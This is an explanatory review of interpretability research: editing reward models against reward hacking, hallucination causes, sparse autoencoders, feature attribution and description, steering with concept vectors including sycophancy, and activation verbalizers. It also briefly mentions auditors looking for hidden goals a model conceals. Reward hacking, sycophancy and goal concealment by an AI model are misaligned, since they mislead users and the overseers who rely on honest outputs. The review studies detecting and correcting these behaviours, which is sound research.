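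w_new = w − αPw

Setting α to 1 removes the reward head's sensitivity to the directions. The researchers chose values from 1.10 to 2.50, so each edited head penalises what it used to reward. At 2.50, the penalty is 1.5 times as strong as the original preference.

The edit improved all eight models on the targeted patterns and beat fine-tuning on examples from the same benchmark. The smallest model's score rose from 53 to 86 percent. The paper's text gives an average gain of 21.1 points, but the scores it lists for the eight models give an average gain of 24.0. According to the text, all eight also improved on the other patterns, but the listed scores fell slightly for three. Average scores on RM-Bench, a separate test, rose for seven of the eight, but Liu and colleagues considered RM-Bench results when choosing α, which weakens this as evidence of general improvement.

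The researchers tested whether the directions represent reward hacking or only a general preference for style. Removing a style direction alone lowered accuracy on the targeted patterns by 0.8 points on average. Removing what remained of each hacking direction without its style component raised accuracy by 5.3 points, and removing the complete directions raised it by 16.7. Style alone therefore does not explain the improvement.

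But the method selects pairs in which the bad answer got the higher score, so the average difference must point towards something the head rewards, which could include traces of GPT-5-mini's phrasing, since that model wrote all the flawed legal and policy answers. The 419 pairs from the older benchmark are a better check, and the results were mixed. Six of the eight models got better at rejecting off-topic answers, but four got worse at rejecting polished but flawed ones. Liu and colleagues did not use the edited reward models to train a language model, so it is unknown whether the edit would reduce reward hacking in practice.

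### Hallucination

Du's papers contain much less experimental evidence about hallucination, in which a model fluently produces false or irrelevant statements. The 2023 survey by Zhao and colleagues mostly collects other researchers' findings about the causes. Models do badly on facts that are rare in their training data. Repeated training text can also do harm. In one experiment, a model with 800 million parameters performed only as well as one half its size when 10 percent of its training data was repeated text. That experiment measured general performance, so its connection to hallucination is indirect. The survey also reports that models are overconfident and have trouble recognising the limits of their knowledge.

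Another cause of hallucination resembles the shortcuts in BERT. Models sometimes answer with a word that often appears near the question's words in the training data, rather than with the correct one. For example, a model asked for a country's capital might name its most famous city. These findings suggest remedies such as better training data, but users can't use them to tell whether a particular answer is invented.

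Ferrando and colleagues, cited in the 2025 survey of sparse autoencoders by Shu, Du and others, found directions inside language models that indicate whether the model recognises a person, film or other entity. These directions might help detect hallucination. Changing them could make a model refuse a question about an entity it recognised, or invent details about one it didn't. But recognising an entity doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since a model can recognise a famous footballer and still get the player's birthplace wrong.

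The signal and the causes listed in the 2023 survey do not come from Du's own experiments. The closest experiment among his papers at the main language-processing conferences is a 2025 study by He, Du and four colleagues. They used sparse autoencoders to steer models towards chosen behaviours, including truthfulness, and succeeded more often than existing methods. They tested whether they could make answers more truthful, but did not test whether they could explain why a model had invented an answer.

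## What can sparse autoencoders and other views of a model's internals show?

To steer a model towards truthfulness, or check whether it recognises a footballer, researchers first have to find the relevant concept in its activations. Examining neurons one at a time often fails because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. Two neurons, for example, can represent only two features if their directions must be perpendicular, but many more if the directions can be closer together. Features whose directions are not perpendicular interfere with one another, though this does little harm as long as few are active at once.

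*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as a promising way to separate these overlapping features. Du is the survey's last author, and his group has built several methods on SAEs.

### How an SAE takes an activation apart

An SAE's encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list f, in which most entries are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation from a dictionary of directions, adding them up in the amounts given by f:

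f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_pre) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_dec

The W's are learned weights, the b's are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_d is the direction of one SAE feature. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the feature activations, so a larger λ leads to fewer or weaker active features.

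Suppose the activation is (3, 4), λ is 0.1, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Leaving out the offsets, the codes (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) both rebuild the activation exactly. The sparsity penalty is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 for the first code and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for the second, so training favours the second. But the model might use the first direction for French and the second for legal language. The SAE would then represent the activation with one "French legal text" feature instead of the two that the model uses separately. The loss doesn't depend on how later layers use the activation, so a low loss can't rule this out. The problem is most likely for concepts that often occur together, since a combined direction would otherwise rarely reduce the penalty.

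Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries. Yao, Zhang and Du (2026) vary k with the complexity of the text. In tests on ten language models, their SAEs rebuilt activations better than SAEs with fixed sparsity and scored higher on interpretability. But a sparse code can still merge two concepts. With k = 1, for example, the toy SAE would have to use the combined direction.

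### The limits in the survey

*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* lists incomplete dictionaries among the method's limits. If a researcher finds no feature for deception, the model may still represent deception in a way the SAE missed. The 2024 paper on how language models work called the dictionary predefined, but the survey states, more accurately, that nobody can set its concepts in advance. Researchers choose the number of entries, such as 131,072 for one SAE trained on Llama-3.1-8B, but training determines what the entries stand for. The method also assumes that concepts correspond to directions and that an activation is a sum of a few of those directions, which nobody has proved for large language models.

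SAEs also reconstruct activations imperfectly. The survey cites *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), which found that when an SAE's reconstructed activations replaced GPT-4's own, the model's prediction error rose to about that of a model trained with 10 percent of the compute. Prediction error falls slowly as compute grows, so this doesn't mean that GPT-4 lost 90 percent of its abilities. But an explanation based on SAE features leaves out whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

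The survey's claim that training SAEs takes more compute than training the language model is too strong. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in 2024, contains more than 400 SAEs and covers every layer of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Google said training the SAEs took about 15 percent of the compute it had used to train the 9-billion-parameter model. That is a lot of compute for a university group, but most researchers can now download SAEs instead of training them.

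The survey also describes SAE research as weakly connected to earlier work. One useful connection is to gradient attribution, which can help show whether an active feature affects the answer.

### An active feature may not affect the answer

Researchers usually work out what an SAE feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most. In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu and colleagues argue that this is not enough for steering, because a feature can be active without affecting the output. Their method, GradSAE, estimates the influence of feature j on the answer as

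gⱼ ≈ fⱼ · ∂p/∂fⱼ

where p is the model's score for the answer. They average this product over the words of the input. The formula itself was not new. Gao and colleagues had already ranked features by activation times gradient to find ones related to profanity in GPT-2.

Shu and colleagues tested the ranking on Gemma 2 9B Instruct, using reading-comprehension questions that the model had answered correctly. They set the top-ranked features to zero, and the table gives the percentage of answers that still matched exactly.

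| Features set to zero | Ranked by activation | Ranked by GradSAE |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 94.8 | 80.5 |
| Top 10 | 91.8 | 51.2 |
| Top 30 | 75.4 | 37.8 |

Removing the ten lowest-ranked features left about 98 percent of answers intact under either ranking. So active features differ greatly in their effect on the answer, and activation strength predicts that effect poorly. The comparison favours GradSAE, however, because it calculates its gradient from the answer that the test is meant to disrupt, while the activation ranking uses no information about the answer. The experiment also doesn't show what the influential features represent. Some might hold the content of the answer, and others might help the model answer questions of any kind.

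A second experiment suggests that many of these features do not hold the content. Shu and colleagues replaced the top features with those from another question about the same passage, to see whether the model would answer that question instead. At best, with ten features, the model gave exactly that question's answer 8.0 percent of the time, compared with 4.6 percent when they chose features by activation. Removing the top features can break an answer, but replacing them rarely produced the other question's answer. The phrase "causal influence" in the preprint's abstract became "influence" in the published one.

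### Testing what a feature responds to

Researchers still have to work out what even an influential feature stands for. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAE features, uses a language model to describe each feature from the texts that activate it most. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats such descriptions as hypotheses. GPT-5 reads ten strongly activating texts and proposes four explanations. It then writes new texts to test them and uses the measured activations to accept, reject or revise each explanation. A feature can have several descriptions if it responds to several things.

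Neuronpedia described one feature in Qwen3-4B as "English negative contractions using 'n't'". In SAGE's tests, "won't" and "don't" did not activate it, and SAGE's final description covers only "can't". Another feature, in Gemma-2-2B, responded to locks in computer code but not to a sentence about a door lock.

These tests have an advantage over those in FaithLM because researchers can measure whether "won't" activates a feature, whereas nobody knows the true reason for an answer. Han and colleagues scored descriptions of 120 features, ten from each of four layers in three models. Generative accuracy measures whether someone can use the description to write text that activates the feature, and predictive accuracy measures how well the description predicts activations on unseen text. Averaged over the twelve layers, SAGE raised generative accuracy from 0.30 to 0.59, but predictive accuracy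 only from 0.64 to 0.71.

The gap between the two gains matters because SAGE's loop repeatedly writes texts to activate the feature, which is close to what generative accuracy measures. A description that is too narrow can also score well on that measure. If a feature responds to both "can't" and "cannot", the description "can't" still produces activating text every time. Predictive accuracy should reveal the omission, but it improved by at most 0.04 in any layer of Qwen3-4B. Han and colleagues say that generative accuracy tests causal validity, but it tests only the text's effect on the feature's activation, not the feature's effect on the answer.

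He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, use the same kind of feedback to train the model that writes the descriptions. They train it in two rounds, using activation scores to reward better descriptions. Their abstract reports improvements over established methods on most measures, particularly in writing text that triggers a feature and in distinguishing texts that activate it from texts that don't.

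### Do SAEs help with steering?

If SAE features separate a model's concepts, they should make its behaviour easier to control. The evidence is mixed. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared methods for steering Gemma 2 models and detecting concepts in them. Prompting was the best way to steer, and SAEs did worse than simple baselines on both tasks. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* acknowledges this result, along with work by Kantamneni and colleagues in which simple probes beat SAEs.

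One of those baselines, difference-in-means, needs no SAE. For sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, a researcher collects sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers, averages the activations for each group and subtracts one average from the other. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations makes it more sycophantic. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use an SAE to improve this vector instead of replacing it. Their method, SDCV, gives each SAE feature a score:

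s = |mean₊ − mean₋| / (σ₊² + σ₋²)

A feature scores high if its average activation differs between the two groups and its activation varies little within each. SDCV multiplies the activations of the k highest-scoring features by a factor m, rebuilds the model's activations from the features, adds back the part that the SAE had failed to rebuild, and computes the vector from the result. The same procedure works for vectors taken from a linear probe.

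Zhao and colleagues report gains of 4 to 16 percentage points on six concepts for Llama-3.1-8B, although one of the twelve gains on that model was only 2 points. The table below shows their success rates, averaged over the six concepts. A success rate here is the increase, in percentage points, in the share of answers that show the intended behaviour.

| Model | Type of vector | Without SDCV | With SDCV |
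|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Linear probe | 9.7 | 18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Difference-in-means | 19.0 | 25.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Linear probe | 6.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Difference-in-means | 9.0 | 10.0 |

Each concept had only 50 test prompts, so a difference of 2 percentage points is one answer. Some gains were small because there was little room to improve. On political speech, 42 of Gemma's 50 answers already leaned left without steering, and every method, including SDCV, raised that to 50. But on Llama, the researchers tried seven values of k and five of m, so they could choose SDCV's settings from up to 35 combinations. They split their data into one part for building vectors and one for testing, with none set aside for choosing these settings. This probably inflates the gains, though the direction of the results on Llama is consistent.

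Steering also sometimes produced incoherent text. In one steered review of a Bela Lugosi film collection, the model wrote "Head of your horse and bring out the video cables!" Both models were base models rather than assistants, so we should expect some incoherence.

SDCV never uses the meaning of the features it selects, so nobody has to read their descriptions, even on Llama, where k could be as high as 50,000. SDCV's success is therefore evidence that an SAE can filter activations, but it gives little evidence about whether people can understand the features. As a check, Zhao and colleagues amplified the features SDCV had not selected. Steering usually got worse, as they expected, but sometimes it hardly changed. They suggest that part of the concept may have been spread over the features they had treated as noise, which would mean the SAE had not separated it cleanly.

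*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, also from 2025, tested whether more interpretable SAEs are better for steering. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three language models and ranked them by both properties. The rankings agreed only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.3, and the association disappeared once the researchers selected the features that most changed the model's next-word predictions. This fits the GradSAE results, since knowing what activates a feature doesn't establish what it does to the output.

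Some of the Du group's other work suggests the same. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) improved models' reasoning by steering them with SAE features, then did so with directions computed straight from the activations. HARVE, the repair method for reward models, also finds its directions without an SAE, by averaging differences between answers. When researchers already know which behaviour they want and have examples of it, they may not need an SAE. An SAE is more useful when they don't know what to look for, because it can find features that nobody thought to label. But the descriptions of those features then need the kind of testing that SAGE attempts.

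### Putting activations into words

Activation verbalization trains a language model to describe an activation in ordinary sentences, without using the dictionary. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses two models. The first, the donor, reads a text of up to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the researchers take one activation from the donor. A small network called an adapter converts this activation into vectors that the second model, the decoder, can take in as if they were words. The decoder also receives a question, such as "What was this person's profession?", but not the text.

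The Universal Activation Verbalizer (UAV) uses one decoder to explain activations from models of different families. In earlier trained systems, such as the one in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a model explains only its own activations. The UAV relies on an adapter to convert activations for the decoder, and each model it explains needs a new adapter for every layer studied. Training has two stages. The first trains the adapter so that the unchanged decoder can reconstruct the original text from the converted activations. The second trains the adapter and a small set of extra weights in the decoder to answer questions, using about 950,000 question-answer pairs.

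UAV did about as well as the earlier systems or better. On questions about facts, with Qwen3-4B as both donor and decoder, it scored 0.37 on BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to the reference answer. *Activation Oracles* scored 0.16 and another system, LatentQA, scored 0.35. With Llama-3.1-8B the three were much closer. None of these scores is high, since a perfect match scores 1. Harmless differences in wording can lower a short answer's score, but with scores like these many answers could still be wrong, and an answer that names the wrong profession is just as fluent as one that names the right one.

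A decoder could also give fluent answers while ignoring the activation and guessing from the question. Zhao, He and colleagues checked for this by removing parts of the system. The original decoder did badly without an activation, especially on facts. After fine-tuning, it did much better at classification even without the adapter's output, presumably because it had learned what typical answers look like, but it remained much weaker than the full system on facts and summaries. The activation therefore supplies information for those two tasks, while a plausible classification may come more from the decoder's training than from the donor.

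Even a correct answer shows only that the information was recoverable from the activation. If the donor is given a film review and the decoder outputs that the film is a comedy, the donor may not have used that fact to classify the review as positive. The researchers acknowledge this, calling UAV "a representation readout rather than a causal or mechanistic explanation". A stronger test would be to edit the activation until the decoder stops outputting "comedy", and check whether the donor's classification also changes.

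Verbalization is most attractive for finding information that a model conceals, but this is also where its output is hardest to check. UAV's training questions are about the input text, so the researchers have reference answers, but an auditor looking for a hidden goal has none. SAE features aren't an easy source of extra training data either. Karvonen and colleagues tried about 45,000 automatically written feature descriptions, which cost roughly $1,000 to generate, but left them out of their final system.
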